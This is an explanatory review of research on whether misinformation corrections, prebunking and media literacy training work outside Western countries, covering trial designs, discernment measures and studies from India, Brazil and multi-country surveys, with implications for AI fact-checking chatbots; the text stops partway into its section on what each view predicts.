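# Do misinformation corrections work across cultures, and what follows for AI fact-checking

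## What corrections and inoculation are, and what it means for them to generalize

Misinformation is false information, whether it is an honest mistake, deliberate disinformation or state propaganda. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, uses this broad definition. Psychologists, political scientists and fact-checking organizations have tested many ways to counter misinformation, mostly on people in North America and Europe. Fact-checkers in India, Brazil or Kenya, and companies that now offer fact-checking chatbots, need to know how far those results apply elsewhere.

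### The interventions

A correction is a message that explains why a specific claim is false. Corrections published by checking organizations are called fact-checks, and researchers also refer to correcting claims as debunking. In *Researching and Countering Misinformation in the Global South*, the political scientists Badrinathan and Chauchard describe an example from South Africa, where Bowles and colleagues worked with an NGO to send people fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months.

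Inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about a false claim or manipulation technique before they meet it, and gives them a weakened example with a rebuttal. The name comes from vaccines, which use a harmless dose to prepare the body for the real infection. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s. To inoculate people against one claim, election officials might tell them a week before a vote to expect a video of a "stuffed" ballot box, show a still from a similar hoax, and explain how the seals on the boxes work. Inoculation against a technique teaches people to recognise a trick, such as scare language or a fake expert, without addressing a particular rumour. *Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking* used this approach in five humorous live-action videos starring a well-known Indian influencer. Teaching a technique avoids having to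 guess the rumour in advance, but viewers then have to spot the trick themselves when it appears in a new story.

Media literacy training teaches general skills for judging news, such as checking who published a story, without targeting any one claim. Badrinathan gave people in India an hour of this training in person.

In *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2024) sort nine types of intervention partly by what they aim to change. Nudges target behaviour, educational methods target competences, and refutations target beliefs. We can therefore judge whether an intervention works only after specifying the outcome.

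### What trials measure

The narrowest outcome is belief in the corrected claim. A trial randomly assigns half its participants to read a correction of a rumour, then asks everyone how accurate the rumour is. The correction may change this belief without changing related ones, so Carey et al. (2025), who corrected specific claims of election fraud in two countries, also asked about confidence in elections, the legitimacy of past winners and how common fraud is.

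People may believe false items less because they have become better at telling true from false, or because they have started to doubt everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that most trials should show people both true and false items and use discernment as the main outcome, meaning the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones.

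An invented trial shows the difference. Participants rate headlines for accuracy on a five-point scale, and the treatments change their average ratings as follows.

| | True items | False items | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before treatment | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| After treatment A | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| After treatment B | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| After treatment C | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

If the researchers had shown only false headlines, A and B would have scored the same, since both cut false belief by 0.5. But B also cut belief in true headlines by 0.5, so it produced general scepticism without helping people tell true from false. That can do net harm, because true news is far more common than false news. If a reader sees nine true stories for every false one, B lowers their belief in all ten by half a point.

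Treatment C is there because discernment can mislead too. It ties with A on that score, yet people now believe false items slightly more than they did before. Guay and colleagues therefore ask for a second step, in which researchers report the effects on true and false items separately. They also want researchers to declare before the experiment how much a gain on true items should count against a gain on false ones. (In a real trial the comparison is with an untreated control group, so the figure to look at is how much more discernment changed among treated people than among the others.)

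An Indian trial by Garg and Yadav, summarized by Badrinathan and Chauchard, had a result similar to treatment B's. People who received weekly digests about misinformation became better at identifying false items, by eleven percentage points, but they also believed true news less. Reporting only the first result would have made the trial look like a clear success.

The difference between two average ratings can also change simply because people use the rating scale differently. Some researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from a general readiness to say "false". *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, and found that inoculation games and videos improved people's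 ability to separate reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. That conclusion is disputed, because analyses using the same method have also found that some inoculation games mostly made players more suspicious.

Measuring discernment also requires someone to judge which items are true and which sources deserve trust. Badrinathan and Chauchard point out that where governments or private interests have captured the press, it may be wrong to count trust in established outlets as discernment.

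Willingness to share is a separate outcome from belief, because people forward things they doubt and don't share things they believe. In most trials, participants are asked whether they would share an item, and their answer has no consequences. Actual sharing is harder to observe and to change. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports null results from two preregistered field studies of what people shared online. In the South African WhatsApp trial, people learned more about how to verify information and came to trust social media content less, but they hardly changed what media they used or how often they checked a claim.

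Persistence is tested with an unaided follow-up, in which participants later judge claims without the correction or chatbot in front of them. This matters for AI fact-checking because people who answer correctly with a chatbot's verdict on screen may be repeating it without having learned to judge the claim themselves.

### The people in the samples

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) gave the standard account of who takes part in psychology experiments in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, which coined the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted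 entirely of undergraduates in psychology courses.

Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies and found that people in different societies often respond differently, and that participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are frequently outliers. Even the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, varies in strength between societies. They accept generalizing from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that a phenomenon varies little between populations, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. In many domains, WEIRD samples are not near the middle, and whether the effects of corrections vary little between populations is the question here.

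A correction depends on people reading it, trusting whoever sends it and having a channel that delivers it. If nearly everyone in a trial reads fluently, has heard of the fact-checker and saw the message on an open social network, researchers cannot learn from the data how well the correction works when any of these conditions changes.

The WEIRD critique gives reason to doubt that corrections and inoculation generalize, but it doesn't predict that they will fail to. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, and they took no position on whether the differences they found were cultural, environmental or genetic. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the complaint about samples and added one about methods. People in different places may behave differently in an economic game because they understand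 the situation differently, even if their psychology is not deeply different. The same could happen in a misinformation trial. A villager whom a visiting interviewer asks to rate headlines might mistake the exercise for a school test or a check on her loyalty to the government.

The Global South means the developing countries of Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. The term "non-WEIRD" also covers rich, highly educated places such as Singapore, so a successful trial there is weak evidence about rural Pakistan.

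### Four things "generalize" can mean

In the weakest sense, an effect generalizes if it has the same direction everywhere, so a correction that lowers belief in Ohio also lowers it in Lagos. The claim that the effect has the same size everywhere is much stronger. Researchers usually express size as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and call 0.2 small. If individual ratings in the invented trial had a spread of 1, the half-point drop in false belief would be a d of 0.5.

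A correction may have a smaller effect in one country than in another because fewer people there believed the claim to begin with. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, found that differences between countries came largely from how accurate people thought the false news was, with India at one extreme. A smaller effect therefore need not mean that people resist corrections.

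The size of an effect also determines how many people a trial needs to detect it. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a simple two-group trial needs about 390 people per group for 80% power to detect a d of 0.2. With 200 per group, the power is about 50%. A small trial in a new country that finds "no effect" is therefore poor evidence that the correction failed there, though people often cite such trials as if they showed this.

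An effect on one outcome may also fail to carry over to another. If a survey in Nairobi shows that a correction lowers belief in a rumour, it doesn't follow that a WhatsApp campaign will slow the rumour's spread, because the survey measured belief, not behaviour. The null results on real sharing suggest that inferring one from the other is risky even within one country.

A trial can cover six continents and still recruit similar people on each, so the last question is whether the new trial reached a different kind of person. Guess and colleagues gave Indians tips for spotting false news, and the tips improved discernment in an educated online sample but had no effect in a rural one. Whether the intervention generalized to India therefore depends on which Indians are meant. Badrinathan and Chauchard note that online panel members in the Global South tend to be better educated and more digitally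 skilled than their compatriots, and that women are heavily underrepresented online in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In *Towards the study of world misinformation*, Ronzani (2025) raises the same concern about the 16-country study, whose online convenience samples may consist of "lookalikes" of WEIRD populations.

### What "culture" stands for

Much of the evidence on whether corrections work "across cultures" concerns more mundane conditions than the values, norms or habits of thought that people asking the question usually have in mind. Badrinathan and Chauchard's list of what sets Global South countries apart includes very little culture in that sense. They list encrypted messaging apps, where no platform can attach a warning label; weak states that struggle to get official information to citizens; captured media; patchy internet access; and technology companies that put little effort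 into moderating languages other than English.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people in several countries judged pro- and anti-Russian claims. People who got their news through messaging apps were worse at telling true claims from false ones, and greater press freedom was associated with better recognition of false pro-Russian claims. These are correlations, and people who rely on messaging apps may differ in other ways, but neither variable measures national character. Susceptibility to misinformation also varies within countries. In Indonesia, younger, educated and wealthy people were more likely to believe falsehoods. In one large Indian town, older respondents were better at discernment, the reverse of the usual North American finding.

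Sometimes a cultural explanation and a practical one fit the same result. After an inoculation game produced no significant effect in rural India, Panizza and colleagues suggested, as Ronzani reports, that the players may have had little experience of digital games, or that inoculation may work poorly where teaching by metaphor and analogy is uncommon. Only the second explanation is cultural, and one trial is not enough to tell which is right. The difference matters because each obstacle needs a different remedy. If people have trouble reading, a voice message may help. If messages are encrypted, the remedy may be a tipline, a messaging account to which people send doubtful claims for checking. If people distrust the sender, the message should come from someone else. But if the obstacle is how people reason about claims, none of these will help much, and designers will need a new approach.

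One position is that corrections work everywhere, because people in very different countries believe a false claim less after someone shows them it is false, and the differences between countries are modest. Other researchers think the effect depends on local conditions, so an intervention that has worked well in the United States may do nothing where people read little, distrust institutions or get their news in private chats. The newest position is that AI dialogue overcomes the limits of both corrections and training. Its supporters have in mind an AI fact-checking assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model that judges the claims users send it and explains its verdict. Unlike a fixed message, such a chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons for believing a claim, in that person's language.

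## The case that corrections work in every country

Researchers who expect corrections to work everywhere think that revising a specific belief in response to specific evidence is ordinary human reasoning, and that psychologists happened to study it first in rich countries. People don't need a Western education or a free press to follow an explanation of why a vaccine cannot alter DNA, so corrections should work wherever they reach people who find them at least somewhat credible.

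### Why the effect should travel

Bayesian updating, a standard model of how to respond to evidence, makes the argument more exact. A person starts with some odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader in Lima thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that fact-checkers are three times as likely to reject a false rumour as a true one. When she reads a fact-check that rejects the rumour, her odds go from 1:1 to 1:3 and her belief falls from 50% to 25%. If her neighbour also starts at 50% but thinks fact-checkers are only 1.2 times as likely to reject a false rumour as a true one, the neighbour's belief falls to about 45%.

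In this model, trust in the fact-checker changes the size of a correction's effect but not its direction. A correction would raise belief in a claim only if the reader thought the fact-checker was more likely to reject true claims than false ones. People might reasonably think this of a fact-checking desk that a government runs to protect itself, but few are likely to think it of an independent one.

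Motivated reasoning is a rival account in which people defend beliefs that suit their party or group. It predicts that people will resist corrections and that, in extreme cases, a correction will strengthen the false belief, which is called a backfire effect. Some earlier experiments on vaccine myths produced backfires. If backfires were common, using one country's corrections in another would be risky, because political and religious loyalties differ between countries.

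### Trials in many countries at once

In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using two of them in all four countries. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas exposure to misinformation raised it by less than 0.07. Belief fell in every country, the effect varied surprisingly little between countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

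The fact-checkers helped to start the study that tested their work. Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021) explains that Full Fact, a British organization, planned it with Africa Check, Chequeado of Argentina and the two academics, and that they decided to write up the findings whatever the outcome. That decision guards against a failure going unreported, but not against fact-checkers picking their clearest articles for the test. The similar results across countries also need careful interpretation, because only two of the 22 fact-checks allow a like-for-like comparison. For the other twenty, a difference between Nigeria and Argentina could come from the claims as easily as from the people.

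The next trial was larger, and its results were more modest. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, surveyed 10,600 people in the United States, France and Germany and in seven countries of the Global South (India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Peru). Each participant completed three rounds, each about a different false claim. Two claims were the same in every country: that the Gates Foundation would profit from the vaccines, and that mRNA vaccines change people's DNA. The third was a rumour from the participant's own country. In each round, the participant was randomly shown nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by a fact-check, and then rated the claim's accuracy on a four-point scale. The fact-checks of the two shared claims came from the American site PolitiFact and were translated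 where necessary.

Among participants who had seen neither the rumour nor the fact-check, 51% agreed with the claim about the Gates Foundation and 36% with the claim about DNA. Misinformation made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points, and corrections made them more accurate by 0.16.

The 0.09 loss is relative to people who saw nothing, while the 0.16 gain is relative to people who saw only the misinformation. Much of the correction's effect was therefore to undo harm that the experiment had just done. People who saw both the misinformation and its correction were only 0.08 points better off than people who saw nothing.

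Two weeks later, Porter and colleagues asked participants in seven of the ten countries (all but Nigeria, Peru and South Africa) the same questions again, without reminding them of what they had seen. This follow-up could use only the comparison with people who had seen nothing, because everyone exposed to misinformation had received a fact-check at the end of the first survey. The gain had shrunk from 0.08 to 0.03, which Porter and colleagues report as 39% remaining. The remaining gain just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

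Corrections reduced belief in both trials, but by quite different amounts. A drop of 0.59 is about 15% of the distance between the ends of a five-point scale, while 0.16 is about 5% of the distance on a four-point scale. The subject may explain part of the difference. By mid-2021 people had been hearing claims about COVID-19 for more than a year, and Porter and colleagues suggest that one more false item could therefore have little effect. The same may be true of one more correction.

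The ten-country data contain almost no sign of backfire. Porter and colleagues ran 1,920 versions of their analysis, varying the claim, the countries, the control variables and the subgroup of participants, and a correction significantly worsened accuracy in 24. If corrections had no effect, chance would produce about twice as many. Corrections had the least effect on the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines, but misinformation had no detectable effect on them either. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* reports that fact-checks corrected false beliefs among university students in China without backfiring. They worked better on students who thought the fake news could harm them personally.

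Corrections did not work equally well in all ten countries. If some populations were harder to correct than others, the two shared fact-checks and the local one should have worked best in the same countries. Porter and colleagues found no meaningful link between how well the shared and local fact-checks worked. Ten countries are too few to be conclusive, but the result gives little support to the idea that each nation has a fixed level of resistance to correction. The quality of the fact-check, and how easy the rumour is to refute, may matter more.

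Corrections also wear off in rich countries. Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022) describes an experiment with similar results in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the effects had not persisted in the American and British follow-up surveys. This is consistent with corrections working everywhere, since fading is a general weakness and doesn't show that they suit only some cultures. It may also have a simple remedy. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that short "accuracy reminders", which make a correction easier to recall, significantly extended its effects.

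### Evidence for a common psychology

In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar and colleagues found that in every country studied, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking, cared more about accuracy and valued democracy more were also better at telling true headlines from false ones. The study did not test corrections, but this result bears on the premise that people everywhere process false claims in much the same way.

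They also tried two light interventions that say nothing about any particular claim. An accuracy prompt asked people to rate one unrelated headline before they decided what to share. The other intervention showed them four tips for spotting false news that Facebook had developed. Both widened the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and their willingness to share false ones, and the prompt did so about twice as much as the tips. (Participants in every country nevertheless rated the tips as more helpful, which is a reason not to choose interventions by asking users which they like.)

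The tips had much the same effect everywhere, but the effect of the prompt varied a lot between countries. It worked best where people could recognise false headlines when asked about accuracy but were still willing to share them. Across the 16 countries, the size of this gap between judgement and sharing had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of the prompt. The gap was larger in richer, less corrupt and less collectivist countries, so the prompt helped more there. A prompt can only remind people of what they already know, so it does little where many believe the false headline. It can therefore work the same way everywhere and still help least where false belief is most common. A correction should have less of this problem because it supplies the missing information.

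People were better at telling true from false in countries that were more individualistic, had more open political systems and scored lower on power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. This is the closest these trials come to a finding about culture. Arechar and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and such traits tend to occur together, so comparing 16 countries cannot show which trait matters, or whether any does. The finding is also about how well people judge headlines unaided, not how they respond to corrections.

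### What the reviews add

In *Interventions to Counter Misinformation*, a review for the American aid agency USAID, Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) collected 155 randomized studies of 11 kinds of intervention. They report strong evidence that debunking and inoculation are generally effective in both the Global North and the Global South, but mixed evidence for media literacy training.

The verdict for the Global South rests on far fewer studies. Over 80% of the 155 took place in the Global North. In the shorter version they published in 2024, Blair and colleagues count 49 debunking studies in the North and nine in the South. The review also includes the ten-country vaccine trial, so it does not independently confirm that trial's results. Blair and colleagues base their verdict on the finding that most studies lowered belief in misinformation, which is better evidence of the effect's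 direction than of its size. Nine studies are enough to show that corrections have worked in several developing countries, but not to show which conditions they depend on.

Blair and colleagues also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners about what would work in the Global South. The experts were most optimistic about media literacy, training for journalists and changes to platforms, which are among the least studied interventions. They were least optimistic about informational and psychological interventions, including debunking, though these have the best record. They may underrate the trials, or, since many of them work on these problems in practice, they may be thinking of how hard it is to get a correction to the people who believe the rumour, which most trials don't test.

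The most quoted average for corrections comes from Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin, who pooled 75 studies of misinformation about science in 2023 and concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.11, not distinguishable from zero). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attributed this null result to averaging two different quantities. One was how far a correction lowered belief among people who had seen the misinformation. The other, entered with a minus sign, was how much of the misinformation's influence survived the correction. The statistics blog Data Colada compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost, counted as a negative, gives zero, even though the dieter lost five pounds.

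In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the calculation as a test of whether corrections eliminate a false belief rather than just reduce it. On their measure, zero means that a correction removed as much of the misinformation's influence as it left behind. Only 28% of the experiments reported both quantities, so pooling let them use every study. They estimate the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39 (95% CI 0.28 to 0.50). That is well below the 1.14 to 1.33 in a 2017 meta-analysis, and it may still be too high, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished.

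The two sides disagree mostly about what counts as success. Both accept that corrections reduce belief in false claims about science and that some of the false belief usually survives. If the studies behind the 0.39 figure come from a similar mix of countries to those Blair and colleagues collected, the figure mainly reflects results from rich countries.

### How far the inference goes

These results are strong evidence that corrections work outside Western countries too. A fact-checking campaign in a given country might still fail, because several features of the trials made success more likely than it would be outside them.

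The participants were people whom online survey companies could reach. Of the 54,757 who began the 16-country survey, Arechar and colleagues turned away 20,216 because they had no social media account or failed simple attention checks. In Nigeria and South Africa, the survey was available only in English. In some countries, the participants were also much better educated than the national average. Arechar and colleagues found no sign that education changed the effects of the prompt or the tips, which is somewhat reassuring. But hardly anyone in such a sample struggles to read, so the comparison is largely between more and less educated people who are all comfortable online. In India, literacy tips that helped an educated online sample did not help a rural one, and Badrinathan's hour of in-person training produced no overall improvement. Tips and training are not corrections, so these results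 don't refute the claim that corrections work across countries, but they do show that findings from online samples may not apply to other people.

The ten-country trial also ensured that participants received the correction. The fact-check followed the rumour straight away, and participants who received a video could not immediately skip it. Porter and colleagues doubt that people outside surveys read fact-checks so closely. Many people who see a rumour on WhatsApp will never see the correction. If a fact-check reached one in twenty of the people who had seen the rumour, an effect of 0.16 points among its readers would average 0.008 points across everyone who had seen the rumour. Porter and colleagues could also test only rumours that fact-checking organizations had already checked, in countries that had such organizations.

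Participants in the ten-country trial rated only false claims, so the trial cannot show whether some of the fall in belief came from general scepticism. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports a study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who saw realistic social media posts and were then asked about both true and false claims. The interventions, including fact-checking, lowered belief in the false claims but also made people more doubtful of the true ones. None of the three places is in the Global South, so it is still unknown whether corrections also increase doubt about true claims there.

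The corrections changed beliefs about vaccines but had no detectable effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated or their general attitudes to vaccines. The evidence for no effect is stronger for attitudes than for willingness. The trial had 80% power to detect an effect on attitudes as small as 0.055 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected even a slight change. For willingness, the smallest effect it could detect with the same power was 0.27 standard deviations. If accuracy ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the effect on belief was only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an equally large effect on willingness.

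Porter and colleagues offer two explanations for why corrections might change only people's beliefs. The rumours may never have been what put people off the vaccine, in which case refuting them would change little. Or people may accept a correction because the fact matters too little to them to argue over. If the second explanation is right, corrections succeed so widely partly because people have little at stake in accepting them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to change behaviour with fact-checks.

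## The case that local conditions decide whether corrections work

Several researchers who study India, Brazil and parts of Africa doubt that fact-checkers there can predict their results from the success of corrections in online surveys. Badrinathan and Chauchard argue that many findings based on Western data probably do not carry over to the Global South. They say that even corrections and warning labels, which have the best record in rich countries, would need to be redesigned for local use. Their argument rests on practical conditions such as encrypted apps and captured media, and does not assume that Indians or Brazilians reason differently.

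This claim has a modest version and a bold one. The modest version is that corrections do less good where conditions are worse, which few opponents would dispute. The bold version is that bad conditions can cancel the effect entirely, even for someone who has just read or heard the correction.

### How each condition would weaken a correction

Encrypted group messaging makes it harder for a correction to reach the people who saw the rumour. Facebook can attach a fact-check to a post, so people who see the post also see the fact-check. Nobody outside a WhatsApp group, including WhatsApp's staff, can read its messages, so a fact-check reaches the group only if a member finds it and posts it. Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, adds that false stories on Indian WhatsApp almost never come with a link, so readers have no publisher to judge. But messaging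 may affect beliefs less than this suggests. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports a Brazilian experiment in which people who used WhatsApp less in the weeks before a presidential election saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs changed little.

Where there are few fact-checkers, most rumours go unchecked or are checked only in a language other than the one in which they spread. Ronzani notes that fact-checkers in authoritarian states also face legal pressure and threats to their safety. This probably affects which claims they correct as well as how many, since the state's own falsehoods are the most dangerous to correct.

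Where weak states fail to inform citizens, people turn to relatives and informal networks for news. Captured media also make corrections less informative. In the Bayesian model from the previous section, a denial doesn't change a reader's belief if she thinks the outlet would deny a damaging story whether or not it was true. *Social Media and the Influence of Fake News on Global Health Interventions* describes a trial in Fortaleza, Brazil, that aimed to reduce dengue in children. Many Brazilians distrusted public institutions, residents resisted the first visits, and false stories about the trial soon spread on WhatsApp. The stories accused the same researchers who knew best why the stories were false.

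Rumours from relatives and neighbours come with a personal endorsement. Suppose two people each give a rumour a 50% chance of being true. One hears it from a stranger and stays at 50%, while the other hears it from her sister and moves to 75%. Both then read a fact-check that they think is three times as likely to reject a false rumour as a true one. Each person's belief falls by 25 points, which leaves the first at 25% and the second at 50%.

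There is some evidence that the drop is also smaller. *Infodemics and health misinformation* summarizes a meta-analysis that found an effect of d = 0.24 for correcting misinformation from peers, against 0.48 for misinformation from news agencies. The confidence intervals are wide (0.11 to 0.36 and 0.15 to 0.81), so corrections of peers may not be half as effective. The simple model does not predict a smaller drop, so another factor may contribute, perhaps the awkwardness of deciding that a relative is wrong.

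Low literacy makes any written fact-check harder to use, and people new to the internet may not know that fact-checkers exist. In Badrinathan's focus groups in the Indian state of Bihar, only a minority had heard of fact-checking websites, and even fewer could name one. A woman who had recently bought a smartphone told her that when it brought news from distant cities, she felt God was speaking to her directly. Yet among the people in Bihar whom Badrinathan did not train, those with more digital skills spotted fewer false stories, though the more educated spotted more.

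Religious and partisan identity can make a correction feel like an attack. Many Indian rumours concern cows, which are sacred to many Hindus, and some accuse minorities of slaughtering them. A Hindu nationalist may feel that accepting that such a rumour is false would mean siding with her opponents, and so look harder for flaws in the correction. Or she may accept the correction privately but still tell an interviewer, out of loyalty, that the rumour is true.

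Encryption and a shortage of fact-checkers mainly affect whether people receive a correction, while illiteracy, distrust, family ties and identity affect how they respond to it. Survey trials usually show the correction to every participant, so a failure in such a trial is evidence that local conditions decide whether corrections work even when people see them. People who make this claim rely heavily on three studies.

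### An hour of training in Bihar

Badrinathan ran her trial during the general election of May 2019 in the city of Gaya in Bihar, the Indian state with the lowest literacy rate. All 1,224 participants had their own phone, WhatsApp and at least six months of internet access. Only one household in five contained anyone who qualified, so even this face-to-face sample left out the least connected people.

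Interviewers spent 45 to 60 minutes in each home. They taught two-thirds of the participants to trace a photograph's origin with a reverse image search and to use the fact-checking site Alt News. They also went through a flyer with them that corrected four false political stories. The false stories favoured the ruling party, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), for half of the trained participants and went against it for the other half. The remaining third of participants heard about plastic pollution instead.

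About two weeks later, after people had voted but before officials announced the results, the interviewers returned with fourteen news stories, twelve of them false. Trained participants did not spot significantly more of the false stories than the control group. With 406 people in the control group and 818 trained, the trial had 80% power to detect a d of about 0.17, so the null result is fairly good evidence that any effect was small. There was also little room for improvement, since participants classified an average of 9.91 of the twelve false stories correctly, and fewer than 10% believed any given one of the six least popular.

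The average concealed opposite effects in different groups. Among people who did not support the BJP, training raised the number of pro-BJP falsehoods they spotted by 0.277 out of six. Among BJP supporters it lowered the number by 0.135, or about one extra mistake for every seven people trained. There was no such split for the anti-BJP stories. Badrinathan attributes the result to motivated reasoning but wants more evidence that the backfire is robust. Party workers were knocking on doors several times a day, which may have strengthened party loyalties, and she warns against concluding that this kind of training does not work. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) found that a much longer school programme in Bihar did improve discernment.

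The main outcome of the Gaya trial was a general skill, although people often cite the trial as evidence about fact-checking. Ronzani, for example, describes it as a test of fact-checking interventions that failed to reduce belief in false claims. Each trained participant had received corrections of only four stories, so she had received no correction for at least eight of the twelve false stories in the final test. The closest thing to a test of corrections came at the end of the first visit, when the interviewers asked about two stories they had just debunked. Fewer than 5% of participants still called either of them true. Few people in Gaya believed many of the rumours in the first place, so this is weak evidence that the corrections worked, but it gives no sign that people resisted them.

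The overall null result therefore does not contradict the cross-country trials of corrections. The split between parties is a bigger problem for the view that corrections work everywhere, because the same party loyalties would affect how people respond to a correction of a single claim.

### Rumours before Brazil's 2018 election

The Brazilian trial did test corrections of individual claims. For *Fake News, Fact Checking, and Partisanship*, Batista Pereira, Bueno and colleagues (2022) interviewed 2,236 people face to face in the state of Minas Gerais from 4 to 6 October 2018, just before the first round of voting. They used six widely spread false rumours. Two were favourable to the Workers' Party and its leader, the former president Lula, such as a claim that the Pope had said Lula's biggest crime was trying to fight hunger. Two were against the party, such as a claim that a British magazine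 had named Lula the world's most corrupt president. The other two were celebrity gossip, for example that the model Daniella Cicarelli has six toes.

Interviewers read the rumours aloud and showed the images that had accompanied them on social media. They told a randomly chosen half of the participants that a fact-checking website had found the rumour false, then asked everyone whether they believed it. About a third of the sample believed the rumours, though belief in individual rumours ranged from 18% to 57%. The correction did not significantly increase rejection of the political rumours or the gossip. It also failed among people with no party attachment and those whose party it favoured.

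Batista Pereira and colleagues pooled earlier experiments, almost all from the United States and Western Europe, and found an average effect of 0.36. Their own estimate was significantly smaller, although they had more participants than the average study in the pool. They did not preregister their analysis, but that matters less here than it would for a positive result, because researchers who try many analyses are more likely to find a spurious effect than to miss a real one.

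This is the best evidence for the bold claim, but it also counts against most of the mechanisms that are supposed to explain it. Interviewers read the correction aloud to everyone in the correction group, so neither encryption nor illiteracy was the obstacle. Party loyalty can hardly explain why people went on believing that a model has six toes. Brazil did not lack fact-checkers either, since a single site labelled 194 political stories false in the three months before the vote. Distrust of fact-checkers and the influence of friends who had shared the rumours remain possible explanations. Batista Pereira and colleagues suggest both but did not have the data to test either.

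The correction may also have been too weak. It gave a verdict and added that people fabricate such rumours to mislead others, but it did not explain what was wrong with this one. Batista Pereira and colleagues reply that longer corrections have not worked better in earlier research. Badrinathan and Chauchard also found that a bare "I don't think that's true" could correct rumours in Indian group chats as well as a detailed rebuttal. But readers may know the people in their group chats, whereas a bare verdict from a website can persuade only people who already trust the website. An explanation gives others something to judge for themselves. If this is right, short verdicts could work in countries with familiar fact-checkers and fail in Minas Gerais, where giving reasons would help.

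### Zika and yellow fever

The third study concerned Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause microcephaly, in which babies are born with abnormally small heads. Brazil had a Zika epidemic in 2015 and 2016. Scientific American's *Attempts at Debunking “Fake News” about Epidemics* reports that in a face-to-face survey of 1,532 Brazilians, more than 63% wrongly believed that genetically modified mosquitoes spread the virus. Over half blamed childhood vaccines or a chemical that kills mosquito larvae for the rise in microcephaly.

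*The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks* (Carey, Chi and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered online survey experiments that tested corrections in Brazil in 2017 and 2018. The Zika message used World Health Organization material to reject the claim about modified mosquitoes. It did not lower belief in that claim, but it did lower belief in six of nine true statements about the epidemic, so people got worse at telling true claims from false ones. Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020) adds that the damage to accurate beliefs appeared in both years, so it was probably not a fluke. Carey and colleagues suggest a "tainted truth" effect, in which people who learn that something they have heard is false start to doubt other things they have heard.

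In 2018, just after an unusually severe outbreak of yellow fever, the same team tested corrections about the disease and found them more effective. Neither set of corrections changed people's intentions to protect themselves or their support for mosquito control.

The country alone doesn't easily explain this contrast, because the Zika and yellow fever experiments both tested Brazilian adults online, and both diseases were in the news at around the same time. One clear difference is that Brazilians knew yellow fever much better. Researchers confirmed Zika in Brazil only in April 2015, and *Brazil’s scientists scramble to solve the Zika puzzle* (2016) still called its link with microcephaly "suspected" the following March. People who had watched experts work out the facts about Zika in public had some reason to be cautious about another official message.

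The novelty of a disease cannot fully explain the result either. Emily Vraga, who studies health communication, told Scientific American in 2020 that the Zika result would probably apply to the new coronavirus. A year later, Porter and colleagues found that corrections of vaccine rumours lowered false belief on average across ten countries, including Brazil. By then the claim that a vaccine rewrites DNA conflicted with well-established biology, whereas researchers had been learning the basic facts about Zika as the epidemic spread. Fact-checks have made people more doubtful of true claims in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong as well as in Brazil.

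### What each view predicts

Both sides expect a correction to fail if nobody receives it, so a disappointing WhatsApp campaign is not evidence for either side unless researchers know who opened the message. In a useful test, people receive the correction and one local condition varies.

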